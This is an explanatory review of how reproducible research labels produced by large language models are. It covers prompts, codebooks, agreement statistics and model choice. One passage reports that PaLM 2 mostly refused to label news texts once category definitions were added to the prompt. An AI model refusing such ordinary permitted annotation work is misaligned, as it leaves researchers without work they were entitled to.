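# Reproducibility of Research Data Labelled by Language Models

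## What a model-based annotation pipeline is and what it means to reproduce one

Text annotation means giving each text in a collection a label from a fixed set, so that a researcher can count and compare what the texts contain. For example, a survey organisation may sort thousands of free-text answers by topic, or a political scientist may mark which speeches mention the economy. Traditionally, student assistants or experts labelled the texts using a codebook, which contains written definitions of each category and rules for deciding doubtful cases. Researchers now often use large language models instead, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models follow instructions in ordinary language and need no separate training for each new set of categories. Researchers then use the labels in tables and regressions like any other variable.

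An annotation pipeline is everything between the raw texts and the finished labels: instructions, model, settings, checks on the output, retries, and any rule for combining several answers. One complete set of these choices is a configuration. Much of the difficulty with reproducibility arises because two careful researchers with the same texts and codebook can easily end up with different configurations.

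The practice spread before anyone had agreed on standards for it. In October 2024 Törnberg, in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, called the field "something of an academic Wild West". The best count of methodologists' recommendations comes from *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), for which Baumann, Röttger and colleagues searched five databases for papers on models as annotators in computational social science. They found 1,592 papers and kept 93, published between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 85 (91.4%) recommend using models for annotation, at least under certain conditions, and 8 advise against it. Among the 85, 48 (56.5%) disregard validation, which means checking a model's labels before relying on them. Papers that do cover validation mostly go no further than simple performance figures. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues found only four that mention that label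 errors can lead to false conclusions in the later statistical analysis.

All 93 papers benchmark models or give advice, rather than use model labels to study something else, so the 91.4% measures enthusiasm among people who write about the method. Many of the papers ignored validation even though 77 of the 93 tested models on real datasets. Presumably some scored a GPT model on an existing dataset but never told readers to check the model on their own data.

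There is less evidence on actual use. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) collected papers from prominent journals in which researchers prompted a model to measure a social concept. No paper from 2022 qualified, and the final set runs from 2023 to 2025. A search of the *American Journal of Sociology*, the *American Sociological Review* and the *Annual Review of Sociology* found no qualifying papers. The practice is therefore recent in leading journals, and more common in some than in others.

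### One text through the pipeline

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives an example from educational research that is small enough to trace by hand. A simple chatbot with a fixed list of questions asks university students to set a goal for the coming week. One student wants to catch up on geography reading, will use either the book or a friend's notes, and plans to measure progress by the number of pages written per day. The annotation task is to judge how specific that goal is.

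The codebook scores each goal 0, 1 or 2. A vague goal with no details, such as "Prepare for the tutorial", gets 0, a goal with some description that is still partly vague gets 1, and a goal whose terms are all clear gets 2. Someone chose the number of levels, the borders between them and the examples.

The prompt is the text that the model receives. Most systems divide it into a system prompt, which holds the task and stays the same for every text, and a user prompt, which holds the text to label. The prompt can differ from the codebook, so publishing only the codebook does not show what instructions the model was given. In the first demonstration by Fang and colleagues, the system prompt calls for a specificity score from 0 to 2 but does not define the scores. A fuller version describes a 1 as "an actionable or concrete goal", wording that does not appear in the original codebook.

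Next, a program sends both prompts to a model. The call names the model and usually a few settings. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next token (a word or piece of a word), and at 0 it should nearly always pick the most probable one. A seed sets the starting point for any remaining randomness, and a token limit caps the length of the reply. The example uses Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, with temperature 0, seed 123 and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The provider's defaults apply to the other settings.

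Baumann and colleagues point out that model services set many values by default, sometimes without the researcher's knowledge. Researchers cannot always change these values. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) called nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 and requested temperature 0 wherever possible. The GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not support the setting and ran at their providers' defaults. Only one of the nine requests named a model snapshot (a fixed, dated version). Two other names resolved to snapshots. The remaining six endpoints returned only the name in the request, and the model behind such a name can change.

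The reply about the geography student contained five numbered observations and ended with a score of 1. A regression needs a number, so a program has to parse the reply, which means extracting the label from it. If the reply is free text, the program must handle "two" as well as "2". Fang and colleagues therefore switch to structured output, in which the request includes a schema that describes the fields the answer must contain. Here the fields are an integer for the score and text for the reasoning.

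A validator, which is a program or a second model, then accepts or rejects the answer. Its strictness is another choice that is easy to overlook. The example's schema requires an integer but gives the range of 0 to 2 only in the field's description, which the validator does not enforce, so a score of 3 would pass. Verma left the validator in its default "lax" mode, which converts data types where it can and ignores extra fields.

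Even a strict validator can accept a wrong answer. Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation*, built a tool whose validator can accept an answer, put it into a standard form, ask again with a shorter list of permitted labels, or stop the run. For a task such as finding the dictionary form of a word, it can reject any answer that isn't in the dictionary, but the model may still pick an entry that is wrong for the sentence. In the student example, a validator would accept a 2 even when the correct label is 1, because both are permitted labels.

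When an output is rejected, the pipeline can retry. Verma appended the error message to the prompt and allowed up to three further attempts. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a study of how computational linguists report human evaluations, used a model to answer codebook questions about research papers. When an answer failed a type check, the pipeline reran the full set of prompts for that paper, up to two more times. Unlike Verma's retries, these reruns gave the model no new information, and they also regenerated answers that had already passed.

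Some pipelines combine several answers before storing anything. To select its papers, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* put two screening questions to three models and kept a paper when at least two models answered yes to both. People then read 356 of the selected papers and found that 72 did not belong.

The pipeline's final output for the geography student's conversation is a specificity score of 1 in a spreadsheet. The dataset also holds each student's course grade, and in a regression of grades on specificity, that 1 represents the whole conversation. The log determines how much a later reader can learn about how the score was produced. The notebook by Fang and colleagues writes one row per conversation with the prompt, model, settings, score and reasoning. The tool by Tichý and colleagues records every attempt, including the answers that the validator rejected.

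### Agreement beyond chance

Most checks on a pipeline compare two sets of labels for the same texts. The labels may come from two runs, two models, or a model and a person. Raw agreement is the share of texts on which the labels match. It overstates the coders' reliability when a category is rare, because two coders who answer "no" for nearly every text will match most of the time regardless of the texts' content.

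Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Take 100 texts and two coders who agree on 90 of them.

| Each coder says yes to | Both yes | Both no | Split | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 texts | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
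| 10 texts | 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

In the lower row, each coder labels a tenth of the cases yes, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. This low figure reflects a real weakness, because when one coder finds a rare case, the other confirms it only half the time. In the upper row, the second coder confirms 45 of the 50 cases the first one finds.

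The correction can change which labels look better. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, three annotators matched the lead authors' consensus on 81% of yes/no questions and 69% of single-answer multiple-choice questions. Kappa was 0.51 and 0.52, so the apparent advantage of the yes/no questions vanished. (A sample methods paragraph later in the same paper, oddly, gives 73% and 0.54 for the yes/no questions.)

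Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more coders. Krippendorff's alpha also takes any number of coders, tolerates missing labels and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones. To compute it, researchers divide the disagreement they find between the labels ($D_o$) by the amount that chance alone would produce ($D_e$) and subtract the result from 1, so alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$. Fang and colleagues print ten pairs of scores from their first structured run. The model and the experts agree on three conversations, and the model's score is one point higher on the other seven. If disagreement is the squared difference between scores, it averages 0.7 within the ten pairs and 0.9 over all possible pairings of the twenty scores, so alpha is 1 − 0.7/0.9, or 0.222.

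That number is poor, and it doesn't show that the model scored higher than the experts every time they disagreed. The model's average score is 1.7 and the experts' is 1.0. The model never gave a 0, and it put five of the six goals that the experts had scored 1 into the top class.

### Four meanings of "reproducible"

Someone who asks whether such labels are reproducible may want to know any of several things. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional association of survey researchers, offers a workable division. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, propose four criteria, which look like this for the student goals:

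| Criterion | Question | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Does the same configuration give the same result again? | Score the same conversations twice and change nothing |
| Sensitivity | Does the result survive other reasonable choices? | Reword the prompt or use another model |
| Performance | Do the labels match reference labels? | Compare the model's scores with the experts' |
| Validity | Do the labels capture the intended concept? | Ask whether high scores go to specific goals or to goals that are good in some other way |

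The task force applies reliability to estimates and conclusions, and does not expect a model to repeat its exact words. For annotation, comparing the individual labels is also useful. If ten texts in a 100-text dataset change from yes to no between two runs and ten others change from no to yes, the prevalence of the label (the share of texts that carry it) stays the same, even though a fifth of the texts have a different label.

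A pipeline can do well on one criterion and badly on another. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 3,000 tweets. They found a median kappa of 0.91 between runs of an unchanged setup, 0.76 between different task designs and 0.54 against the majority of human labels. Rerunning each setup would have produced only the first of these figures.

Good performance with doubtful validity is harder to detect. In the student example, the model overrated seven conversations. Its stated reason for giving one of them a score of 2 was that the goal was "specific, measurable, and actionable". The researcher had not asked for measurability or actionability, which are separate qualities. The stated reason is also model output and may not be what produced the score, so it is only a clue. Fang and colleagues followed it, revised the prompt over several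 rounds and raised alpha to 0.894.

The improvement is in performance, and it would be evidence of validity only if the experts' scores themselves measured specificity. Fang and colleagues note that the example does not assess the quality of those scores. If the experts had also rewarded measurable plans, a higher alpha would mean that the model reproduced their mistake more closely. Tichý and colleagues point out that agreement with reference labels measures conformity to an operational definition. For the same reason, Rothschild and colleagues treat validity as a precondition, without which a performance figure has no clear meaning.

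Sensitivity to prompt wording is less of a pass-or-fail matter. Rothschild and colleagues say that when rewording a prompt changes the labels, neither version is necessarily wrong, because the two prompts may express different readings of the same concept or the texts may be ambiguous. They also warn that large changes in the labels can mean the task itself has a validity problem.

### Rerunning the code and repeating the finding

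Suppose the regression shows that students with more specific goals get better grades, and another researcher wants to check this. They can recompute the coefficient from the stored scores and the analysis script without calling a model, which tests the arithmetic. They can rerun the whole pipeline with the texts, prompts and code, which tests reliability, provided the model name still refers to the same model. Or they can measure the same concept with a new prompt and a different model, and see whether students with more specific goals still get better grades.

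Rothschild and colleagues define "replication" as getting the same result under identical conditions and "reproducibility" as getting similar results under similar conditions. They consider replication almost always unattainable in surveys and even less likely with AI. Other fields define the two terms differently, so it is better for authors to say which exercise they carried out.

An exact rerun gives little evidence that the labels are correct. If a configuration with temperature 0 and a fixed seed scored seven out of ten goals one point too high, rerunning it will most likely produce the same seven errors. A new pipeline with a different prompt or model may expose these errors by scoring those goals differently, but not if it errs in the same direction.

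Failures are also easier to interpret in a rerun than in a new pipeline. When unchanged code gives different labels, there are few possible causes: remaining randomness, a change on the provider's side, or a difference in the computing environment. If a new pipeline fails to recover the finding, the original result may be wrong or the new prompt may be worse, and researchers can only tell which by using labels of known quality. They will often face this ambiguity because providers keep retiring models. Once a provider withdraws the model a study used, nobody can rerun the pipeline unless the study used a model whose weights researchers could download and keep.

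## Writing the instructions: codebook content, wording and examples

A prompt can change in content or in presentation. Content includes definitions, boundary rules, background on the texts and worked examples. In the student-goal example, adding the rule that a partly vague goal gets a 1 changes the content, because it gives the model new information about a category border. Presentation includes layout, phrasing and persona, which is a role that the prompt assigns to the model. Putting the rules in bullet points, writing "rate" instead of "score", or opening with "You are an expert in education" changes the presentation.

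If labels depend heavily on how the codebook is presented to the model, researchers who share a codebook but write their own prompts may not be able to reproduce each other's data.

### What a full codebook adds to one line

*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of content with presentation. It uses three codebooks that economists had written for people who label messages from laboratory experiments. One separates promises from empty talk in a public goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a common pot. The other two grade strategic reasoning by level, from 0 to 3 in a voting game and from 0 to 5 in coordination games. A level-1 player responds to players who do not think strategically, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on.

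Two people had labelled every text. Çelebi and Penczynski kept the texts on which both agreed (1,494 for promises, 493 for the voting game and 851 for the coordination games) and counted how often a model matched the agreed label. They tested GPT 5.4 and the smaller GPT 5.4-nano from OpenAI, and two open models from Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 397B and Qwen 3.5 9B. They made about 703,000 model calls for the study in March and April 2026.

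Çelebi and Penczynski split each codebook into category instructions, a description of the experiment, the theory behind the levels (for the strategic tasks) and worked examples, so that they could remove or shorten each part separately. The prompts ranged from one line on the categories to the codebook's text, usually 1,000 to 1,500 words. The table gives GPT 5.4's accuracy in per cent. Some cells are the sum of a reported baseline figure and a reported difference.

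| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| One line, high reasoning | 82.7 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
| One line, examples | 89.8 | 84.8 | 70.0 |
| Full codebook | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook, high reasoning | 73.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Full codebook, examples | 88.2 | 84.0 | 81.7 |

The codebook text added 34 points in the voting game and 31 in the coordination games, but only one point for promises, which is within the noise. Çelebi and Penczynski attribute this difference to what a model learns in training, since promises are common in ordinary text while levels of strategic reasoning are a technical idea from one branch of economics.

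That explanation is incomplete, because the 21 worked examples for promises added 14 points to a prompt that already contained the full codebook. The coders' decisions must have followed some pattern that was missing from both the model's training and the written definition. In the voting game, adding 13 examples to a one-line prompt raised the score by 37 points and did about as well as the whole codebook. In the coordination games, which had only five examples for six levels, the codebook text added 11 points more than the examples did. Çelebi and Penczynski cannot tell whether the number of examples or the nature of the task explains these differences.

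Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but this did not reliably make up for a missing codebook. In the voting game, reasoning lowered accuracy from 47.4% to 35.9%. In the coordination games, it recovered 20 of the 31 points that the codebook added. Once the codebook was in the prompt, reasoning made no significant difference to GPT 5.4 on any task, though it raised the other three models' accuracy on promises by 6 to 9 points.

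The table shows an odd result for promises, where reasoning raised the one-line prompt to 82.7% but adding the codebook's text lowered it to 73.0%. The written rules apparently led GPT 5.4 away from the labels that the two coders had agreed on. Çelebi and Penczynski do not pursue this, but it suggests that the coders' practice differed from the wording of the rules.

Smaller models benefited less from long instructions. In the voting game, the two small models did best with the full category instructions and with the description of the experiment and theory shortened or left out. The 82–88% agreement with humans that Çelebi and Penczynski report in their summary is the range for GPT 5.4 over the three tasks. Across all four models, agreement with the full codebook and examples ranged from 68% to 88%.

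Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, saw a similar split when they had 13 models label texts from 14 political science studies. They wrote a clearer and longer codebook for one of these studies. With it, human coders agreed more with each other and with most of the recent models, but less with Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Codebooks with missing rules

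A codebook that worked for a team of human coders may still lack rules that the team used, because coders who train together and discuss hard cases settle on conventions that nobody writes down. A model, like an outside coder, has only the written codebook. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook for statements in which politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the released codebook reached about 0.43.

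A widely used codebook for sorting news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types of event illustrates the problem of missing rules. In the version that Nakamura and colleagues reprint, one example of a riot is an attack in which rivals kill a man over a land dispute. A man who allegedly shoots at his wife and kills his brother over a supposed affair is an example of "other". Both are private killings, and a newcomer would struggle to name the rule that separates them. The "other" category is for events that fit nowhere else, but its entry lists only five of the eleven alternatives.

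When Tai and Li gave this codebook to Llama 3.3 70B, "other" scored lowest of the twelve categories, with an F1 of 0.404. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision, the share of a label's uses that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the model finds. A low F1 could mean that the model ignored a clear rule, that the rule is missing, or that the human label contradicts the rule, and the score alone cannot distinguish between these causes. Better phrasing can help only with the first.

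Giving the model the codebook is far better than relying on category names. *Experts Rise* cites work by Halterman and Keith in which replacing a bare label with the codebook's text changed the validity of measurements of concepts such as protest.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) treats the codebook as the main way to control quality once models do the labelling.

### Studies in which wording moves the labels

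The phrasing of an instruction can have a large effect even when its content stays the same. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 versions of one instruction, half formal and half conversational. The task was to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a person or a location. At temperature 0, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% with the worst wording to 80.8% with the best. Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%. The best and worst wordings for GPT-4o mini were both single sentences that listed the same six labels without defining them.

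Liu calls the stability of labels across such rewordings inter-prompt reliability. The measure behind it is the share of texts on which two prompts $i$ and $j$ give the same label:

$$PAR_{i,j} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[p_i(x) = p_j(x)\right].$$

Here $N$ is the number of texts, $p_i(x)$ is the label that prompt $i$ produces for text $x$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Twenty prompts make 190 pairs. The mean over all pairs measures overall consistency, and the standard deviation shows whether a few wordings agree less with the rest. For GPT-4o mini the mean was about 0.71. Taking a majority vote over ten wordings raised it to about 0.95 but required ten times as many model calls, and a vote cannot remove an error that most of the wordings share. Like any raw agreement figure, the measure overstates consistency when one label is rare.

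Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, use Krippendorff's alpha instead and automate the rewording. Their prompt stability score comes in two forms, one for repeated runs and one for paraphrases. The computation goes as follows:

1. Separate the task description from the sentence that fixes the output format. That sentence stays the same throughout.
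2. Draw up to 500 texts and label them 30 times with the unchanged prompt. Treat each run as a coder and compute alpha. This is the score within one prompt, a measure of reliability.
3. Have PEGASUS, a paraphrasing model, write ten new versions of the task description at each of 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0. Higher temperatures give versions further from the original.
4. Label the same texts with every version, three times each.
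5. Treat the versions from one temperature as coders and compute alpha again. Resample the data to get a confidence interval.
6. Plot this second score against temperature and see where it falls.

As an example, suppose a model labels four tweets under each of three wordings of the instructions. It labels the first tweet populist under all three wordings, the second populist under two, and the last two populist under none. Of the twelve pairs of labels within tweets, two disagree, so the observed disagreement is 2/12, or 0.167. Five of the twelve labels are "populist", so the disagreement expected by chance is 2 × 5 × 7 / (12 × 11), or 0.530. The score is 1 − 0.167/0.530 = 0.69. Barrie and colleagues set no firm cutoff but advise investigating any score below 0.8.

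They tried the method on twelve labelling tasks with GPT-3.5. Most stability scores were above 0.8 when the same prompt was repeated. When the prompt was paraphrased, several scores fell quickly, even at low paraphrasing temperatures, where the new versions still made sense. The affected tasks included labelling the tone of news articles and guessing a person's vote from a profile without party or ideology. A newer model from the GPT-4o family labelled the news articles more consistently, but the vote-guessing task stayed about as unstable as before. The profiles lacked the information needed for that task, and no model or prompt can supply it.

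The full exercise cost about $158. A 2% sample cost about $3 and showed the same basic trends for most tasks. Automatic paraphrasing also keeps researchers from choosing only the rewordings that give good results. But it has trouble with long prompts, so a person or a stronger model may need to paraphrase a 1,500-word codebook.

Accuracy and stability scores do not show which labels become more common when a prompt's wording changes. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) collected 362,928 labels from three models from 2023. They varied the prompt's length, whether it included definitions, whether it asked for a label or numerical scores, and whether it asked for an explanation. When ChatGPT had to explain its ratings of film reviews, the share it labelled neutral rose from 20% to 54%, compared with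 about 18% in the human labels. A researcher who asked for explanations only to make the labels easier to check would have reported that most of the reviews were neutral.

In that study, adding definitions improved ChatGPT's results by 15 points on news frames and 4 on toxicity, but made no real difference when it judged whether a tweet supports or denies a rumour. With Google's PaLM 2, adding definitions to the news task cut the share of usable answers from 40% to under 1%, mostly because the model refused to answer.

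### Thin prompts, small models and ambiguous texts

Çelebi and Penczynski argue that labels are brittle, meaning they depend on presentation, mostly when the prompt contains too little information or the model is small, which would reconcile these findings with their own. Liu's experiment had both features. Barrie and colleagues used mostly short prompts and an old model, and all three models that Atreja and colleagues tested are obsolete.

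Their experiment supports the point about thin prompts. They tested five layouts and added or removed a persona and a general description of the task. Across the four models, these changes significantly affected accuracy in 30 of 84 comparisons with the one-line prompt and in 6 of 84 with the full codebook. A persona alone never had a significant effect when the codebook was present. Three of the six effects found with the codebook were gains of about 3 points for GPT 5.4 from a sentence that named the game, which is arguably content.

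Model size matters less by this count. With one-line prompts, 7 of 21 comparisons were significant for GPT 5.4, 6 for GPT 5.4-nano, 7 for Qwen 397B and 10 for Qwen 9B. The count does not measure effect size, but it gives no reason to think that a strong model makes a one-line prompt safe to use.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested thin prompts more directly in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten short instructions on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. A minimal prompt might contain only the text and the word "Sentiment:", with no task description or list of labels. The researchers picked the label whose word the model rated most probable as the next word. With minimal prompts, these probabilities were often below one in 100,000, so the choice of label depended on tiny differences that a new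 phrasing could easily reverse.

On multiple-choice questions, clear instructions cut the typical spread in accuracy from 20–30 points to 2–3. The benefit was less consistent on ordinary text classification, and for news topics the instructions did worse than the minimal prompts. Adding two examples per category reduced the spread most consistently. Minimal prompts therefore explain much of the brittleness in this literature, but the ones tested here give much less detail than anything a careful annotator would write. Even Çelebi and Penczynski's one-line prompts are closer to the fuller instructions than to these minimal prompts.

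The results hardest to fit with this reconciliation come from *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026). The study ran six open models of 20 to 72 billion parameters on four political science tasks and kept the codebook content and examples the same in every prompt. Some prompts added either a persona ("an expert political scientist") or a chain-of-thought instruction, which tells the model to reason step by step. On a task that asked whether speeches present the effects of climate change as near or distant, Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 of 0.57 with the standard prompt, 0.64 with chain of thought and 0.23 with the persona. DeepSeek R1's F1 on economic news fell from 0.71 to 0.47 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

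Adding examples also had inconsistent effects. Examples raised DeepSeek R1's score on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68, but lowered the average scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two models that did best without them, by about 0.04 and 0.03.

Some of this may be noise, because the models ran at temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0 and repeated runs would differ anyway. The climate score also averages three questions, and by the shares McLaren and colleagues report, only about 112 of the 1,037 sentences reach the second question and about 45 the third, so a few labels can change the score. Still, a fall from 0.57 to 0.23 is hard to attribute to chance, and neither a sparse prompt nor a very small model explains it. The model's age may be part of the reason, since Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024.

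Ambiguous texts are another cause, which the reconciliation mostly leaves out. Nakamura and colleagues varied their prompts slightly and found that, for most models, labels changed significantly more often on texts that also divided human coders. Çelebi and Penczynski had removed such texts by keeping only those on which both coders agreed. This exclusion mattered for promises, where the two coders' alpha was only 0.48 before they resolved their disagreements.

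The messages were also unusually easy to define rules for, because players wrote them inside games with known rules and payoffs. Çelebi and Penczynski call this a best case. Their finding that presentation hardly matters holds for detailed codebooks, clear texts and recent models. It may not hold for parliamentary speeches labelled with a two-page codebook.

### Stable accuracy can hide changing labels

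Most of these studies report accuracy, but two prompts with equal accuracy can produce very different data. Suppose that 50 of 100 texts are truly "yes". Prompt A wrongly labels 20 of the "no" texts as "yes", and prompt B wrongly labels 20 of the "yes" texts as "no". Both prompts are 80% accurate, but they disagree on 40 texts, and the estimated prevalence of "yes" is 70% with prompt A and 30% with prompt B.

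McNemar's test, which Çelebi and Penczynski use, would find no difference between A and B. It tests whether the number of texts that only A labels correctly differs clearly from the number that only B labels correctly, and here both numbers are 20. The test suits their question of whether one prompt is better, but it cannot establish that the prompts give the same labels. They also report F1, averaged over the categories and weighted by how common each one is, which here is 0.79 for both prompts. Neither measure counts the labels that change between prompts, but their data are public, so anyone could count them.

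Liu's second task shows in real data that an average score can stay stable while a large share of the individual ratings change. Two models rated 1,200 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Liu scored each rating by its distance from the correct one, and for GPT-4o mini the average score stayed between 0.755 and 0.770 across all 20 wordings of the prompt. Liu concludes that the answers hardly depend on the prompt. But when Liu counted only identical ratings as agreement, the ratings from two wordings matched on just 46% to 71% of statements, depending on the pair.

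If label changes in both directions cancel out, the estimated prevalence stays the same, but a regression that uses each text's label may still give different results. If the changes all go one way, as with the neutral film reviews, the estimated prevalence shifts as well. Reiter and colleagues found that changes in task design, such as labelling several tweets per call, moved estimated prevalence in different directions for different models, so a correction worked out for one model may be wrong for another.

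A codebook can also be incomplete even when rewording the prompt barely changes the results. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that a prompt is well specified when paraphrasing it leaves the labels unchanged. When they translated their prompts into Turkish or German and back, accuracy without examples changed by less than one point, yet adding examples would have raised accuracy for promises by 14 points.

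### From draft codebook to frozen prompt

These findings suggest spending most of the effort on the codebook's content and using rewording as a check. The order below combines recommendations from several of the studies.

The codebook should start from the version for human coders, if one exists, and add the conventions that coders learned in training. Each category needs a condition for assigning it, a rule for separating it from similar categories, and examples. Leftover categories such as "other" need their own conditions too. Cleaning up the text matters less. GPT 5.4 did about as well with Çelebi and Penczynski's raw codebooks, which included payment instructions, as with cleaned-up versions. McLaren and colleagues got mixed results from examples, so researchers should test examples before adopting them. They should never take examples from the texts they will later use to measure performance.

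Before piloting a codebook, researchers should set aside a test sample with reference labels and leave it untouched. They can then have people and one or more models apply the codebook to a separate random sample, and read the disagreements. For each pattern of error, Tai and Li ask whether the written rule clearly supports the human label, the model's label, or neither. They read five to ten texts per pattern and revise the codebook only when the same faulty clause recurs in most of them. If a fix would require a new criterion that the concept does not already imply, they treat it as a decision about what to measure rather than a clarification.

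They also replace the category names with codes such as L001 and run the model again. A large drop in performance suggests that the model was relying on the names more than on the definitions. In both codebooks they audited, targeted revisions reduced errors on new texts, although some revisions helped one model and not another.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend finding more difficult cases by reading texts on which several models disagree. The initial random sample is still necessary, because models can agree on a wrong label.

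To test how much labels depend on the codebook's wording, researchers can write about ten rewordings that keep every rule and the output format, then label a few hundred pilot texts with each. They should also run the original wording several times, because some labels change even when the wording doesn't. They can then compute alpha across the wordings, compare the prevalence of every label, and read the texts whose labels changed. If those texts need the same missing rule, the codebook should be revised. If a rewording accidentally dropped a condition, that rewording should be discarded. Texts that allow two readings should be recorded as ambiguous, since forcing them into a category would hide the problem.

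Testing several wordings of the instructions is meant to show how much the labels depend on the wording. Choosing the wording with the best score turns this check into another round of tuning, and choosing the one that gives the result the researchers prefer is worse.

Researchers should fix the full prompt, including examples and output instructions, before labelling the main collection. McLaren and colleagues warn that repeated revision fits a prompt to the sample used for judging it, just as a statistical model can overfit its data. Anyone who has revised the prompt should therefore measure performance once on the untouched test sample and report the result. If the result is poor and the researcher edits the prompt again, that sample has become part of development, and the new version must be tested on a fresh one. As an alternative to revising the prompt, McLaren and colleagues suggest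 giving the model exactly the codebook that human coders received and leaving it unchanged.

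## Choosing a model and getting the same labels again

The choice of model affects how accurate the labels are and whether anyone can produce them again, and these two aims can conflict. The most capable models are usually hosted, meaning they run only on the provider's computers and the provider decides when to change or remove them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so a researcher can download an exact copy and keep it.

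### Different models lead on different tasks

McLaren and colleagues gave their six open models the same codebook text, without examples, and ran them on the same hardware. A different model had the highest F1 on each of the four tasks.

| Task | Texts | Best model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a proposal in EU finance ministers' debates, from 1 to 5 | 1,110 contributions | Llama 3.1 | 70 billion |
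| Whether speeches present climate effects as near or distant | 1,037 sentences | Qwen 3 | 32 billion |
| Tone of economic news, positive or negative | 420 excerpts | DeepSeek R1 | 70 billion |
| Topic of New Zealand parliamentary speeches, eight categories | 4,165 speeches | GPT OSS | 20 billion |

Llama 3.1 did best on approval, the only task it led, even though it and Qwen 2.5 had the lowest averages over the four tasks. Anyone who chose a model by average rank would have rejected Llama 3.1 for that task. GPT OSS and Qwen 3 were practically tied for the highest average, more than 0.15 above the lowest. GPT OSS has the fewest parameters of the six models.

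Size was also a poor guide among models with the same family name. Gemma 3 improved with size and then levelled off. Qwen 3 alternately rose and fell from one size to the next but trended upward overall. DeepSeek R1 peaked at 8 billion parameters, then dropped sharply and had only partly recovered at 70 billion.

DeepSeek R1's odd pattern is probably due to its smaller versions being built from models of two other families. The developer trained these existing models further on reasoning text from the full 671-billion-parameter model. The 8B and 70B versions started from Llama and the other four from Qwen 2.5. McLaren and colleagues discovered this only when they looked into the strange results, because the model names in Ollama, the program they used to run the models, don't include the original family. A family name and a size may therefore not be enough to identify the model that labelled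 a dataset.

Some of the close results may be noise, but Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, also found that no model did best on all seven of the management research tasks they tested.

McLaren and colleagues therefore advise against choosing by published benchmarks. They suggest shortlisting two or three model families that fit the budget and testing them on a few hundred human-labelled texts that cover all the categories. The best model's score on those texts will somewhat overstate its accuracy. If six models each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best score on 300 texts would be about 83% by luck alone. Real models share many errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the accuracy to report is still the one from the untouched test sample.

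The resources a model uses also matter, especially for anyone who plans to label the texts several times. In the tests by McLaren and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 used about twenty times as much energy as Llama 3.1, a model of the same size. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters needed fewer resources than DeepSeek R1 with 1.5 billion.

The shortlist should also include encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are an older and much smaller kind of model. A researcher trains an encoder on labelled texts, and it then outputs one of the categories instead of writing an answer. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?*, compared ChatGPT, several open language models and DistilBERT, a small encoder, on yes/no questions about tweets from US news media. The language models' performance varied considerably between tasks, and DistilBERT generally did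 better than all of them.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, still recommend RoBERTa as the benchmark that a language model should have to beat. Once trained, an encoder such as RoBERTa gives the same text the same label every time if the computing environment stays the same. But it needs human-labelled training texts, and its measured performance depends on how the researcher divides these between training and testing. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that RoBERTa can score 0.81 on one division and 0.90 on another.

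### Open and hosted models

The main argument for open weights is that a researcher can run the same model again in ten years. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, urge psychologists to prioritise open models for similar reasons. Someone who runs the model can also control the temperature, the software and how the computer groups the texts, which a hosted service may not allow.

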